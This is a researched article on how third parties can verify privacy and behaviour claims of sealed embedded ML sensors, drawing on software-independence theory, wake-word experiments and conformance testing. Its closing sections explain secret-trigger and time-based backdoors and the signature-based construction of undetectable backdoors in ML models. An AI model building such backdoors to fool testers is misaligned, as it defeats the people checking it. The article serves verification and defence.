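# Checking what an embedded machine-learning device does without trusting its maker's software

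## The closed sensing unit and what a third party would have to check

Embedded machine learning, also called TinyML, runs a trained model on the small computer inside an object such as a doorbell or thermostat, instead of sending the object's readings to a data centre. This saves bandwidth and energy, lets the object react sooner, and can keep pictures and sound inside the device. The computer is usually a microcontroller, a single cheap chip that contains a processor, memory, and input and output circuits. The ESP32-S3, a microcontroller from the Chinese company Espressif, has 512 kilobytes of working memory. A phone with eight gigabytes has about sixteen thousand times as much.

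A person detector is a simple example of a closed sensing unit. It has a small camera, a microcontroller and three pins, two of them for power. At regular intervals, the microcontroller takes a picture, runs a model on it, and puts a high voltage on the third pin for as long as the model detects someone. This switches on a lamp or heater connected to the pin. The firmware, which is the software the manufacturer stores permanently in the device, includes the model and determines what the device does with each picture.

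Anyone who puts such a detector in a bedroom has to trust the manufacturer on two claims. The first is that the pin goes high for people and stays low for dogs and curtains. This is a behaviour claim, which concerns the outputs the device gives for particular inputs. The second is that the pictures never leave the unit. This is a data claim, which concerns the information the device stores or lets out. A verifier, meaning a third party who trusts none of the companies involved by default, would want to check both claims without relying on software that those companies wrote, but it is not obvious that anyone can do this.

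### One program, one audit

Most products with a model inside have no separate sensing unit. In *Machine Learning Sensors*, Warden, Stewart and colleagues (2022) describe the usual practice, which they call "sensor 1.0". Developers compile the operating system, the network code, the product's own logic and the model into a single executable and load it onto a single chip. Small operating systems seldom isolate parts of memory from each other, so every other part of the program can read the camera's pictures, including the network code.

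This arrangement is very hard to verify. Even if the model and the camera driver are flawless, pictures could still leak through a bug in someone else's Wi-Fi code. To rule out a back door, deliberate or accidental, an auditor has to check all the software on the device. The next update then invalidates the audit, and an insider at the company could use the update itself to carry out an attack.

The same paper describes the difficulty of debugging wake-word models (a wake word is the phrase that makes a voice assistant start recording) that its authors had shipped as libraries for other companies to build into their products. When a customer reported a fault, the only workable way to find the cause was to rebuild the customer's entire program and its environment on a hardware simulator. The library and the application shared so many resources that nobody could otherwise tell which of them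 had made the audio arrive late. The people debugging it had written the module and had the customer's cooperation, and an outsider with neither advantage would find the work much harder.

### The 2022 proposal

Warden and colleagues propose moving the camera and the model onto separate hardware, with its own processor and memory, that passes only the result to the rest of the product. They call this approach "sensor 2.0" and the unit an ML sensor. They define an ML sensor as a self-contained system that observes something complex in the physical world, uses machine learning on the device to extract useful information from it, and "reports it through a simple interface to a wider system". They concede that "complex" and "simple" are not well defined, and the interfaces in their examples vary. A finger-tap sensor raises one pin for 200 milliseconds, while a unit that reads the digits off an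 old instrument panel sends two 32-bit numbers over a serial connection.

The split also divides the work between companies. The sensor maker builds the sensing unit and writes the software inside it. The integrator buys the unit, builds a lamp or a television around it, and writes the rest of the software.

Several of the design rules are meant to help the verifier. The interface should be slim. A general-purpose processor inside the unit could offer many settings and programming hooks, but the paper advises against exposing them, because tests and privacy evaluations deserve more confidence when there is less to configure. The unit should also have no networking, since a network connection is a very wide interface that invites attacks. The paper recommends a chip without Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or cellular hardware, so that a third party can identify the chip and thereby establish that the unit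 cannot go online. This rule is for ML sensors and does not describe small sensors in general. *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (Stewart, Moss and colleagues, 2024), a survey by several of the same researchers two years later, lists wireless connectivity as optional for TinyML sensors.

The rule against software updates is the most drastic. The processor inside the sensor will probably support updates, but Warden and colleagues want the maker to remove that ability, because an update could invalidate a privacy guarantee that somebody has already checked. Without updates, nobody can repair the model either. They mention concept drift, where the thing a model tries to predict changes over time in ways its training did not anticipate, so its accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. The only remedy for drift or a security hole is to replace the unit. They accept this and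 hold that privacy takes precedence.

The paper allows one exception to the rule. If a farm wants a detector for rodents instead of people, the sensor maker or the integrator could load new model parameters, preferably during manufacture. The paper treats the risk as manageable because no executable code changes. That argument is fair for a data claim, since the code controls where the pictures go, but it fails for a behaviour claim, because the parameters determine what the detector reacts to. Somebody could load parameters that raise the "person" pin only for people of one ethnic group, a kind of misuse the paper warns about, without changing any code.

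### The Person Sensor

In October 2022, Warden's start-up, Useful Sensors, began selling a ten-dollar module called the Person Sensor. In *Launching Useful Sensors!*, Warden described it as an attempt at the first commercial application of the ML sensor approach. *Meet the Person Sensor from Useful Sensors!*, an announcement by the retailer SparkFun, described a camera and a small microcontroller on one board, with a separate pin to signal that somebody is there. The board drew about 150 milliwatts, while TinyML engineers aim for less than one.

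The real product sent out much more information than the single pin of the 2022 example. According to Useful Sensors' *Person Sensor Developer Guide*, the module sends a 39-byte message containing the number of faces and, for up to four of them, the position, a confidence score, whether the face points at the camera, and an identity number from 0 to 7 for people the owner has taught it to recognise. At the module's normal rate of seven results a second, that is roughly 2,200 bits a second. The connection supports 400,000, so the firmware, not the wire, limited how much data the module sent. Useful Sensors gave developers no access to images and no way to change the firmware or the model, partly to make it "simpler for third parties to audit our privacy claims".

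Around December 2023 the company replaced version 1.1 of the board with version 2.0, which had a different image sensor and an ESP32-S3 in place of the old processor. The ESP32-S3 has built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The radio might not be in use, but a verifier could no longer rely on the easy check that Warden and colleagues had recommended. To rule out wireless transmission, the verifier now had to look for an antenna on the board and find out what the firmware did with the radio. Useful Sensors promised "complete software compatibility" between the versions, but it also listed a faster face detector and more accurate face recognition, so the device's behaviour had changed too.

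Buyers could not easily tell which board they were getting. A customer asked in the SparkFun forum thread *If I order Person Sensor by Useful Sensors part # SEN-21231* whether that part number guaranteed version 2.0. Another user, who did not work for SparkFun, inferred from the product photograph that it probably did. An audit of version 1.1 would have given that customer very little information about the module being shipped.

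By March 2025 a would-be buyer in the same thread was complaining that the sensor had been discontinued. SparkFun now marks it as retired, and DigiKey's listing for the same module, *Image Sensor Sensor Evaluation Board*, marks it as obsolete. The company changed its name to Moonshine AI and in July 2025 announced new investment for voice software that runs on the user's own device. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Moonshine AI* lists a talk by Warden at an industry conference in May 2026 about building a voice agent on a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive general-purpose computer.

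The wider class of device has done better than the product. Warden and colleagues cited a Bosch motion sensor as an early example of sensor 2.0. In *20 years of sensing the future*, published in 2025, its manufacturer, Bosch Sensortec, said it shipped more than a billion "intelligent sensors" a year. That is the company's own count of a loosely defined category, and its business grew from tiny mechanical sensors for phones, so few of the billion are likely to be cameras. The analyst firm ABI Research's *TinyML AI Chipset Shipments to Top 4.1 Billion by 2031* excludes personal and work devices and forecasts that shipments will grow by 37% a year. If that rate applies from 2026 onward, the forecast implies shipments of about 850 million chips in 2026.

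Neither number is a count of sealed units. A data claim depends on whether a sensor will release its raw readings, and a sensor that outputs classifications can still release them on request. STMicroelectronics advertises sensors that run a model internally and output "a recognized motion pattern, rather than a raw data stream". This sounds like the 2022 definition, but it doesn't establish that the raw readings are inaccessible.

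### Whose software drops out

Warden and colleagues write that their approach "enables independent verification without trusting software from the developer". They do not specify which of two developers they mean, and the claim is true for one but doubtful for the other.

If a lamp company buys a person detector and writes the rest of the lamp's software, a verifier who distrusts only this integrator can leave that software unread. It runs on a different chip, which receives one voltage from the detector and has no connection to the memory that holds the pictures. The software therefore cannot read the pictures, even if it was written carelessly or maliciously. The verifier would still have to open the lamp to check for a second camera that nobody mentioned. The integrator can also abuse the one bit it does receive, because a year-long log of when somebody is in the bedroom is private information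 even if no picture ever left the unit.

The closed unit does not remove the need to trust the sensor maker, whose firmware runs inside it with the camera and handles every picture. Warden and colleagues write that putting the risk into one component is necessary for third-party privacy audits, "but it is not sufficient", and that inspecting the source code "may also be necessary to achieve high confidence". They expect this inspection to take less time than it would for an ordinary software library, since the program is small and self-contained. They also warn that malicious or careless manufacturers may exploit the reputation of on-device processing, for example by selling a microphone that is not separate from the main chip.

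So the verifier again has to read the maker's software, though a shorter piece of it. The maker has to hand over the source, and somebody has to establish that the chip runs that same program. The verifier cannot ensure this by compiling the inspected source and loading it onto the unit, because the unit must not accept updates. The processor itself supports updates, so the verifier also has to check that no one else can load anything. Source code would not settle a claim about behaviour either under the compromise the authors favour between open and closed products, in which the design is public and the trained model stays secret. An auditor could then trace where the pictures go and still not know what raises the pin. For assurance about the finished unit, the authors look to certification bodies and to standard tests that use labelled pictures on a calibrated monitor.

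A verifier may also distrust the chip maker, and reading the firmware can't resolve that. The program does what the source code specifies only if the processor executes it faithfully and has no undocumented way of reaching memory or the radio. Identifying the chip is also difficult, because several revisions of the ESP32-S3 are on the market under the same part number, according to Espressif's datasheet. The 2022 proposal's only remedy is to choose a simple chip, which limits what could go wrong but still requires trusting the company that made it.

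### Behaviour and data need different evidence

A detector can meet its privacy claims without meeting its accuracy claims, or the reverse. It may leak nothing but fail to notice anyone in a wheelchair, or it may be right every time but keep a picture of each visitor.

Behaviour claims and data claims also differ in what a check can establish. A behaviour claim relates the scene in front of the lens to the voltage on the pin, and an outsider can observe both. A single missed person refutes the claim that the detector catches everybody. Confirming that claim is harder because nobody can stage every possible scene, but each trial is still evidence about it. A data claim is that something never happens on any route out of the unit, including routes the verifier has not thought of, such as the timing of the output pin. If the claim is about storage, there may be nothing to observe.

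Useful Sensors' guide to its Person Sensor, for example, is inconsistent about what the module keeps when it loses power. According to the text, the module loses the record of which face belongs to which number unless developers choose otherwise, but in the settings table, the option to keep the numbers is on by default. An owner can test this in a minute by registering a face, unplugging the module and plugging it in again. If the module recognises the face, it stored something. If it reports no match, the face data may be gone, or it may still be in memory with no function that uses it.

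### Software independence

Election researchers faced the same problem two decades ago. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, many American jurisdictions bought touch-screen voting machines that stored votes only in software. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, set out a requirement that voting systems be software-independent, meaning that no undetected fault or change in their software can cause "an undetectable change or error in an election outcome". The touch-screen machines don't meet this requirement. A machine that prints each vote on paper for the voter to check can meet it, because a hand count of the paper will expose a false total whatever the software did.

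Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, turned the definition into a thought experiment in which an adversary can secretly replace any of the software. If that adversary can change the result without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. Rivest's maxim was to verify the election results, not the voting system. He did not count the software itself as evidence of a changed result, because he considered complex code too hard to evaluate. This standard is stricter than the one Warden and colleagues set. In Rivest's terms, a sensing unit is software-dependent if people can confirm its privacy only by reading its source code.

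Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, put the idea into mathematical form. Write P[S] for the system with correct software S, P[S′] for the same system after any change to the software, v for the input, and a for an audit that returns F when it finds the outcome wrong. In the stronger of their basic versions, the system is software-independent for v and a if, for every S′ and every run E′ of P[S′] on v,

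result(E′) is a result that P[S] could have given on v, or a(E′) = F.

A weaker version requires only that some run of the altered system would fail the audit, so other wrong results could go undetected. For the system as a whole, a single permitted audit must work for all inputs. An audit may use only evidence that the run leaves behind, and it may return F only when something is wrong. Jamroga and colleagues add that last condition because a system that rejects every result would satisfy the original wording, read literally.

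In the person detector, S is the sensor maker's firmware and v is the scene in front of the lens. For a behaviour claim, the result is the voltage on the pin. Somebody in the room can audit it easily, because they will notice if the lamp stays dark while they stand under it. Once the moment has passed, there is no record to check, as there would be with paper ballots. A verifier who wanted one would have to film the room with a second camera, which would defeat the purpose of buying a sealed unit.

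To support a claim about data, the result has to cover everything that left the unit and everything still inside it. Rivest and Wack's definition concerns only correctness, so they suggested "software-independence for voter privacy" as a possible separate property, along with "hardware-independence" for those who distrust the machine itself. The American voting guidelines of 2021 moved partway toward hardware-independence by applying the rule to faults in hardware as well as software, though still only for election results. In Rivest's experiment, if the firmware of a person detector is replaced, the new version can save pictures with no outward sign. The 2022 design therefore makes the privacy of the pictures independent of the integrator's software, but still dependent on the sensor maker's.

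That conclusion applies to a verifier with no equipment. Jamroga and colleagues insist that a system is software-independent only relative to the audits available, so a new forensic method can make a system software-independent, but not if the method is too expensive, too slow or without legal backing. For a ten-dollar module, expense is likely to be the first of these limits to rule out an audit.

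## Laboratory tests of inputs and outputs

A laboratory can check a behaviour claim with a black-box test, which uses only the unit's inputs and outputs. The tester doesn't open the unit or read its firmware, and needs nothing from the sensor maker except the product, which anyone can buy.

### Scenes, readings and error rates

The tester starts with a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as that the unit raises its pin within a second when an adult stands three metres away in ordinary room light. A claim that the unit "detects people" is too vague to test. The tester then arranges scenes, some with a person and some without, and compares the pin's state with an independent record of whether a person was there. This record is called the ground truth, and any errors in it make the test less reliable.

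One reading per scene is not enough, because electrical noise in the camera can tip a borderline picture either way. The tester therefore repeats the reading, changes one condition at a time, and uses several copies of the product in case one is faulty. Two error rates come out of this:

false negative rate = people missed ÷ scenes with a person

false positive rate = false alarms ÷ scenes without a person

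Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, since a detector whose pin is always high never misses anyone. The sensor maker can also lower one rate while raising the other by moving the threshold, the confidence level at which the unit reports a person.

Amazon (2023) uses the terms false rejection rate and false acceptance rate in the acoustic tests for products that contain its voice assistant, Alexa. False acceptance is awkward to express as a fraction because continuous speech doesn't divide into separate scenes. Researchers usually count misactivations (the assistant waking when nobody said the wake word) per hour of sound or per ten thousand words.

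### The model file and the finished unit

Anyone who has the model file can run it on thousands of stored pictures in minutes, which is much cheaper than inviting people to stand in front of a camera. But this tests only one stage of the product. In *Datasheets for Machine Learning Sensors*, Stewart, Warden and colleagues (2023) describe the stages of an open-source person detector they built. The camera takes a greyscale picture of 320 by 320 pixels, which the firmware shrinks to 96 by 96. The model turns the smaller picture into a probability, which the unit sends out as a number from 0 to 255. A poor lens, clumsy resizing or a badly chosen threshold would change how well the detector works without changing the model file.

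Even fitting the model onto the chip changes its errors. The original model classified 76.3% of its test pictures correctly, with a false positive rate of 20.7% and a false negative rate of 26.8%. After the team rounded the model's internal numbers to eight-bit integers to make it smaller, accuracy fell only slightly, to 75.5%, but the false positive rate rose to 23.9% and the false negative rate fell to 25.1%. All the test pictures came from a public photograph collection, so these results do not show how accurate the model is with the unit's own small camera.

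The team also studied the Person Sensor. Its model had a precision of 91.8% at a threshold of 0.7, meaning that 91.8% of the faces it reported were faces. Precision does not count the faces a model misses. Stewart and colleagues give the commercial unit's threshold as about 0.6, and the precision could well be different at that setting.

### A room with 38 volunteers, or 39, or 40

To test finished units, Stewart and colleagues mounted three copies of their open-source detector next to Person Sensors on a wall board, 1.5 metres above the floor. Blackout curtains kept out daylight. Volunteers stood 1, 3 and 5 metres away under three settings of the ceiling lights, which averaged 208, 584 and 1,149 lux (a unit for the light falling on a surface). At each position and light level, the researchers took ten readings from each sensor and averaged them. The volunteers had reported their gender and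 matched their skin to the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone Scale.

| Condition | Open-source detector | Person Sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimmer light | Marginal decrease | No decrease |
| Moving from 3 to 5 metres | Marked drop | Drop of around 10% |
| Gender | Slightly better on men | Small difference |
| Darker skin | Confidence about 20% lower | Confidence about 10% lower |

The write-up is inconsistent about some basic facts. It gives 39 participants in the text, 38 in the figure of results and 40 in the appended datasheets. The percentages fit 38, which would mean 24 men and 14 women. Of these 38 people, 18 would have had light skin, 15 medium and 5 dark. The datasheets also give a different set of distances for the volunteers, 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 metres. The room was nearly nine and a half metres long, so either set is possible.

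The skin-tone result is the most important of these findings, but the readings for dark skin came from only five people. The open-source sensors alone produced about 10,000 readings if every volunteer completed every combination. Repeating readings averages out camera noise, but not the effect of a person's clothing, which the researchers did not record and think may have been significant. The agreement between the two products is not a second confirmation, because both were tested on the same five people. The result justifies a larger test but is too weak to support an estimate of the bias's size.

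A 20% fall in confidence also does not mean that the lamp would miss 20% of people. With the open-source model's threshold of 0.52, a fall from 0.80 to 0.64 would change nothing, but after a fall from 0.60 to 0.48 the lamp would no longer detect the person. Averaging ten readings hides borderline cases, where the pin would flicker. Because a volunteer is always in view, the procedure cannot measure false alarms in an empty room.

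The test conditions may partly explain why light had only a small effect. The researchers suggest that high contrast between people and the background made detection easy at every light level. The dimmest level they tested was 208 lux, much brighter than a bedroom at night.

Stewart and colleagues found that they could not fairly compare the two devices, so the table does not show that the Person Sensor is half as biased as the open-source unit. The Person Sensor looks for faces and draws a box around each one, whereas the open-source unit judges whether the whole picture contains a person. Someone with their back turned is therefore a fair test only of the open-source unit. The cameras also have different fields of view, 110 and 87 degrees. The researchers describe the open-source unit as better at long range, even though its performance fell more steeply with distance.

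Warden and another co-author worked for Useful Sensors, so this was not an independent audit either. It is still useful because it shows that the method needs only volunteers, a light meter and a few cheap modules. A group with no connection to the company could have done the same.

### Two wake-word experiments from 2020

Smart speakers only rarely mistake ordinary talk for their wake word, so testing for these misactivations takes many hours of speech. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television from 12 shows, with just over a million words of dialogue, to seven speakers that ran assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain, where one of the speakers was not on sale. Whenever a speaker woke, they searched the shows' subtitles from 20 seconds before to 20 seconds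 after and counted a misactivation if the wake word was absent.

The study's best-known result, up to 0.95 misactivations an hour, is a maximum, recorded during a single show, *Riverdale*, on an older model of Amazon's Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo". Over all 134 hours of material, the speaker with the most distinct misactivations in the American laboratory was the Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Microsoft's Cortana. It had 54, or about 0.4 an hour. Most misactivations on all the speakers were short, but one in ten on Apple's HomePod lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch part of a private conversation.

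Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, put 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over the indicator on each. They played television, news and collections of recorded speech in 24-hour batches, playing each batch twice. Whenever an indicator lit, they replayed that ten-second passage ten times to confirm the trigger. Two reviewers then independently checked a video recording and threw out any case where somebody had said the wake word or a close variant, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

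Cortana did worst here too, with 197 misactivations on 13 days of English-language material. The HomePod was one of the most reliable speakers in the soundproof chamber, with 8 misactivations in 312 hours, but Dubois and colleagues recorded 51 in 134 hours, a rate more than ten times as high. Part of the gap arises because Dubois and colleagues counted every activation that the camera caught in either round, while Schönherr and colleagues counted only those that happened again on replay, and the HomePod's triggers were less repeatable than Amazon's or Google's. The rest could come from the audio, the room or the speaker's software, and neither experiment can separate these causes.

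The choice of audio affects the misactivation rate. Consumer Reports described an early trial by the Northeastern University group behind the television experiment, in which four Echo speakers misactivated 63 times in 21 hours of audiobooks but only 10 times during nine episodes of a dialogue-heavy television drama. If an episode lasts about 45 minutes, the audiobooks caused roughly twice as many misactivations per hour. Reports of misactivations per hour therefore need to describe the audio played.

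Chance also plays a large part. Most of the misactivations that Dubois and colleagues found occurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs, even though the clips, the speakers and the room were the same. They suspected noise from playing the sound aloud and picking it up with a microphone, or models that change in response to the audio they receive. If a visitor plays a suspicious clip once and the speaker doesn't activate, that is weak evidence that the clip never triggers it.

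### Lights, logs and ground truth

Both teams knew exactly what sound they had played but were less sure whether a speaker had woken and where the sound had gone. To determine both, they relied partly on signals the maker controlled.

Dubois and colleagues pointed a camera at the speakers' indicator lights and manually reviewed every activation it picked up. They checked the results against the activity logs that Amazon and Google show their customers, and against peaks in encrypted network traffic. The camera footage matched the logs for 96.4% to 99.3% of misactivations, depending on the device. In four cases the light came on but the log had no entry, and in three of them the traffic suggested that the speaker had sent audio. The HomePod and the Invoke offered no such log, and the HomePod's ordinary traffic was too heavy for the peaks to stand out. The team treated its count as a lower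 bound because the camera might have missed some misactivations.

The agreement between the camera and the log is evidence against accidental errors, but it is weaker evidence against a dishonest maker, because the same company writes the firmware that switches on the light and runs the server that keeps the log. The company could leave the light off and omit the event from the log.

Schönherr and colleagues gained full control of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic, which let them watch the wake-word software at work. The software gives each sound a score between 0 and 1. In normal use, a score above 0.57 wakes the speaker, turns on the light and starts an upload. From 0.1 to 0.57, the software records a near miss, keeps the light off and sends no audio. The light on that speaker therefore correctly indicated that audio was being uploaded.

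Their chamber held a third-generation Echo Dot, a different model with different software. For the other brands, they compared the light with the pattern of network traffic and found one mismatch: a speaker from the Chinese company Xiaomi appeared to upload near misses for a second check while its light stayed off. A light sensor cannot count those uploads, so the test would have overrated the Xiaomi speaker on any claim about when audio leaves it.

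The light also helped the team to tell whether one or both of the system's models had wrongly detected the wake word. A small model in the speaker makes the first decision, and a larger one on the company's server then checks it and stops the recording if it finds no wake word. Amazon's *Functional Requirements for AVS Products* requires voice-activated products with Alexa to support this check. If the light went off within two seconds, the reviewers normally concluded that only the speaker's model had made the mistake. If it stayed on longer, or the assistant answered, they concluded that the server's model had made it too. About half of the misactivations got past both models, though the share varied with the wake word and for Cortana was only 8 of 197.

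A false detection of the wake word that the server catches is harmless for a claim about behaviour, because the user gets no unwanted answer, but it still matters for a claim about data. By the time Amazon's server rejects the wake word, the Echo has already uploaded at least one or two seconds of speech, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word.

### Evidence since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment at the same scale on the speakers, glasses and earphones now on sale, and the Person Sensor went off the market before anyone published a larger study of it. The rates from 2020 are for old products, but the problem still exists.

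In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), researchers generated imitation wake words with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and selects candidates, and played them in a synthetic voice. The best imitations activated Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time, and Samsung's Bixby 70% of the time. People might also have mistaken some of these sounds for the real wake word. The test shows that sounds designed to imitate wake words could still activate voice assistants in 2023, but it did not measure how often everyday speech does so.

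Two papers report data from assistants in use. In *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026), human annotators judged 1,309 of 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant (36%) to be unintentional. The data are proprietary, and the proportion depends on how the company chose the interactions. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) covers utterances that a mobile assistant could not match to any of its functions. After the researchers removed duplicates, 70.56% of these came from unintended activations. Neither percentage can be converted into unintended activations per hour, so they can't be used to determine whether assistants have improved since 2020. They do show that unintended activation is still common enough for developers to build software to counter it.

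The remedy that *Not All Speech Is Intent* proposes for unintentional activations would make them harder to test for. It checks each activation after the assistant has turned the speech into text, and silently suppresses the response if the activation looks unintentional. A tester who counted unwanted replies would find fewer of them, even though the microphone had activated just as often as before.

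### Conformance tests

Some laboratories routinely test finished units because a certificate or rating requires it. A conformance test checks a product against written requirements, so its scenes and pass marks are fixed in advance. According to Amazon's *AVS Testing and Certification Process*, the manufacturer of a product with Alexa tests it first, and then Amazon or a laboratory it has authorised tests it again. Amazon's *Self-test Your AVS Device* directs manufacturers without a suitable sound room to one of these laboratories. These tests cover the whole unit, including the microphones and casing, but they offer little to a verifier who distrusts Amazon, because Amazon both sets the tests and runs the assistant.

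The closest current example of an outside body testing a closed camera system comes from cars. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, now gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring, in which a camera watches the driver's face and the car warns a driver who looks away or falls asleep. Its laboratories run black-box tests under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026). In one test, the driver watches the road for four seconds, turns within 0.48 seconds to a chosen spot such as the passenger footwell, and keeps looking there until the warning comes or five seconds have passed. The laboratory films the test at 25 frames a second or more and compares the moment of the warning with the time the manufacturer declared, which must be between three and four seconds. The tolerance is 0.2 seconds.

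Euro NCAP randomly picks at least half of the spots the manufacturer claims to cover, and the driver also wears a randomly chosen accessory that hides part of the face. A manufacturer that cannot predict the test has to make the system work in general. Euro NCAP also told Auto Express, a British car magazine, that from 2026 it would reserve the right to vary its scenarios for driver-assistance systems. Random selection does not help if a unit can detect that it is in a laboratory.

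Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) covers a far wider range of conditions than the person-detection study. It requires systems to work in light from 1 to 100,000 lux, for drivers from their late teens to age 80, and for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. The manufacturer must submit a dossier showing this two months before testing, and the laboratory only spot-checks it. The test driver must fall within the specified ranges, but the procedure does not require one driver of each skin type. The evidence that a system works on dark skin may therefore come entirely from the manufacturer, which has an interest in a high score.

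Euro NCAP adds a drive on public roads, during which the tester notes irrelevant warnings. This can catch some of the false alarms that a list of staged distractions would miss. The procedure covers warnings and the car's reactions, but not what happens to the pictures of the driver.

### What an update does to a result

A laboratory result applies only to the combination of hardware, firmware, model and settings that was tested. The Person Sensor has fixed firmware, but its test results still became outdated when the board changed. The datasheet with the volunteers' results has a revision date of January 2024, about a month after version 2.0 came out, but it describes version 1.0 and lists the firmware version as "not disclosed". Stewart and colleagues themselves warn that manufacturers may fail to revise a datasheet after changing a product.

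A firmware update can change a networked device after somebody has tested it. In October 2026, an owner of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses reported that three pairs, from two generations, had saved ordinary conversations although nobody had said "Hey Meta". *Big surprise* (Keverenge, 2026) recounts that the owner had switched off the setting that lets the glasses respond without the phrase, and dated the behaviour to a recent firmware update. A few other owners described similar activations. Keverenge's outlet, Android Authority, had not reproduced the fault and knew of no evidence that it was widespread. Meta replied that the issue "has been resolved" but did not explain the cause.

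The owners had noticed the recordings in Meta's own app and, in some cases, a light on the glasses, the same two kinds of signal that the 2020 experiments relied on. If their account is right, a laboratory that tested the glasses before the update could have passed them, and its report would have been wrong as soon as the update arrived. Meta's repair then made the owners' observations out of date too, and only a new test could show whether the repair worked. Before the repair, Meta's support staff had suggested turning off automatic updates, among other steps, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026). Doing so would keep a tested version on the device but would also block security fixes.

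A device's behaviour can change without new firmware. Amazon stores short acoustic fingerprints of advertisements on each of its speakers so that the advertisements don't wake it. Schönherr and colleagues found that a first-generation Echo had room for 50 fingerprints and received about 40 new ones each week, so a clip from a commercial that wakes the speaker one week might not wake it the next. Dubois and colleagues found that several sounds that had reliably woken their Echo Dots in November 2019 seldom did so in February 2020. They could not tell from outside whether Amazon had changed the model or the speakers had adapted to what they heard. The correction software in *Not All Speech Is Intent* is meant to learn from each user's behaviour on the device, so two units with the same version number would gradually start to behave differently.

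The survey *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) lists firmware versions, drift between versions and independent replication among the things to evaluate in smart glasses. Frequent updates make replication difficult. Two rounds of the television experiment take 268 hours, or about eleven days of continuous testing, and a product may receive its next update before the analysis is finished.

A tester can run a shorter retest using the more than 1,000 verified triggers that Schönherr and colleagues published. Playing all of these ten-second clips once takes about three hours. If an old trigger still wakes the new version, the tester has found a fault. If none does, the result is harder to interpret, because the maker may have trained its model on the published clips, and the update may have introduced confusions that nobody has looked for yet.

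## What input and output tests cannot rule out

Suppose a person detector passes every laboratory trial and is never updated, so the results never go out of date. The tester still has to decide how much to conclude from a perfect score.

### A perfect score

Call the detector's true failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the probability that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can dismiss any value of p so high that a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest value that remains is the solution of

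(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a device passes all 300 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester needs three million trials without a failure.

A Person Sensor produces three million readings in five days at its normal rate of seven a second, but repeated readings of the same person in the same clothes are not independent trials. Only five of the volunteers in the study by Stewart and colleagues had dark skin. If a detector detected all five in thousands of readings, its miss rate for dark-skinned people could still be as high as 45%, by the exact formula with n = 5.

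The bound also holds only for scenes sampled the same way as the test scenes. A perfect score on volunteers who stand facing the camera gives no upper bound on how often the detector misses someone lying on the floor.

### Secret triggers and timers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Suppose the maker of a person detector programs it to ignore anyone who holds up a card with a particular pattern of black and white squares, in five rows of eight. Forty squares allow 2⁴⁰ different cards, about 1.1 trillion. If a tester shows the detector a million random cards, the chance of hitting the right one is

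1,000,000 ÷ 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000009

or slightly under one in a million. Showing every possible card at seven a second would take about 5,000 years, and a tester who doesn't know that the trigger is a card has no reason to show any.

The 3/n bound is still correct in this case, because the failure rate averaged over random cards is below three in a million. But a burglar with the right card does not pick cards at random, and the detector fails every time the burglar uses that card.

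Firmware could also change its behaviour at a set time, without any trigger in the scene. It could count its hours of operation and change after 1,000, almost four times the length of two rounds of the television experiment with smart speakers. A device with a clock could wait for a date. More trials in the same week would not reveal the change if they all ended before it was due. The tester can run the unit for longer, but cannot know how long is enough.

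### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can detect some backdoors, given certain cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays an untrusted company to train a model, and the company delivers the model but secretly keeps a key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input so that the model gives whichever answer the company wants.

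In a simple version of the backdoor, the company divides the input values into n groups and gives each group a secret bit, 0 or 1. The bit specifies whether the number of non-negative values in that group must be even or odd, and the backdoor opens when every group meets its requirement. If the bits are chosen at random, a given input opens the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Someone who knows the bits can make any input open it by changing at most n values. But anyone who reads the network can find the bits.

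To remove this weakness, Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature. In a signature scheme, a secret signing key produces signatures, and a separate verification key checks them but cannot produce them. Write h for the honest model and split its input into a message w, a single bit y and a block of bits σ. The backdoored model is then

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

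In a person detector, an output of 1 could mean "person" and −1 "no person". The company sets y to the answer it wants, signs the message and writes the signature into parts of the picture that nobody looks at. The backdoored model h̃ and the original model h give the same output on every input without a valid signature.

The meaning of "undetectable" depends on what the tester can see. A tester with query access can submit inputs and see only the outputs. The backdoor is undetectable to this tester if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from the original with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The signature construction meets this standard because a tester who found an input on which the models differ would have forged a signature. Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help the tester find another such input, because old signatures don't make new ones easier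 to forge. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, which nobody has proved.

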